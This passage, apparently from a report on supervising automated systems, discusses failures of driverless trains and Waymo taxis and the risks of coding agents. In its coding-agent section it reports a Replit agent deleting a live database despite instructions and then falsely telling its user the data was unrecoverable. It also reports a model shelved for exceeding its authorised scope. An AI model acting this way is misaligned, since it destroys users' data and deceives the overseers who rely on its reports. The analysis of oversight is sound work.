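Even here, a failure that the designers overlooked can be dangerous. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had blocked the command to change direction, so the motors kept their previous setting. If the motors had been designed to stop when that command was missing, the broken wire would only have delayed the train. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving backwards, but the line had no such safeguard against this rare failure.

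### Driverless taxis

A taxi company can't simplify the city in the same way, so it has to limit where its cars go and help them when they get stuck. Cars run by Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, can send a question to remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. The staff answer or suggest a route, but the car continues to drive itself.

Nobody watches each car continuously, and the safety record is good. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. In the company's own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, they had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and roughly 80% fewer with any injury. Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about death rates. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three Waymo would need about 240 million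 miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate.

A system can perform well on average and still fail in a way that is easy to describe. In the school year that began in August 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 times when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. Keeping them off the roads at those times would have been like giving the known 1% of payments to the clerk. Waymo would have lost some business, but the precaution would not have depended on the software fix working.

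A different weakness of remote help became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo later explained that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped in the road while they waited, which made the traffic worse. The company suspended its service that evening.

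A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The fleet then makes 500 requests an hour, and fifteen helpers can answer 900. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car request help every 20 minutes. If all the cars kept moving, they would make 3,000 requests an hour. Cars will therefore stop faster than the helpers can release them, until only about 300 are still moving. The other 700 will be waiting, for about 45 minutes each.

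Every request in this example is a well-signalled failure, and a single stopped car does little harm. But many cars can stop at once for the same reason, and a company that hires only enough helpers for an average day is assuming that its cars get stuck independently.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests to the helpers. This reduces the helpers' workload, but if the software misjudges a junction, there may be nobody to stop the car. Keeping more helpers on standby would avoid that risk but cost more. Sending the cars home as soon as a large power cut begins would avoid both problems, but passengers would lose their taxis when the trams had probably stopped too.

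### Coding agents

AI agents that write software work in two ways. In the first, which Princeton University's submission calls augmentation, the agent proposes a change, automatic tests run, and a programmer reads the change before it takes effect. In the second, which it calls automation, the agent acts directly on a live system. The submission argues that an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

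The submission attributes the wide use of coding assistants partly to human review. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this protection may weaken as the agents improve. A programmer who finds an error in every third change has good reason to read carefully, but may hardly look at the next change after approving 500 good ones in a row. Automatic tests run the same checks every time, but they miss some errors too.

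In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

The only safeguard was the instruction to make no changes, which worked only if the agent obeyed it. The agent's report of the damage was also wrong, so anyone who relied on it would have given up recoverable data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the databases agents use for development from the ones customers use.

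By the supervision formula, a check is worth its price where $qL$ is large, either because failures are likely or because they are expensive. So a firm that can't predict which actions will fail may still know which failures would be disastrous. Suppose an agent fails on one action in 10,000, at random. A failure costs $100 on 99% of its actions and $100,000 on the other 1%, which can delete live data. A $5 check that catches 70% of failures saves, on average, less than a cent on an ordinary action and $7 on one that can delete data. The firm can let the agent work unattended on the ordinary actions and require approval for the rest, which costs an average of 5 cents across all actions.

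The approach requires the agent to stay within the limits set for it. If an agent that should only edit a test database finds a way to reach the live one, it is no longer restricted to actions the firm considered harmless. Limits enforced by separate software are much safer than written instructions, but a capable agent may still find gaps in them.

OpenAI encountered this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

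Being better at the assigned task doesn't make up for this kind of failure. The firm in the example can leave 99% of its agent's actions unchecked only because it knows they can't cause a large loss. If the agent sometimes exceeds its authority, the firm no longer knows $L$ for any action, so it can't tell which are safe to leave unchecked.
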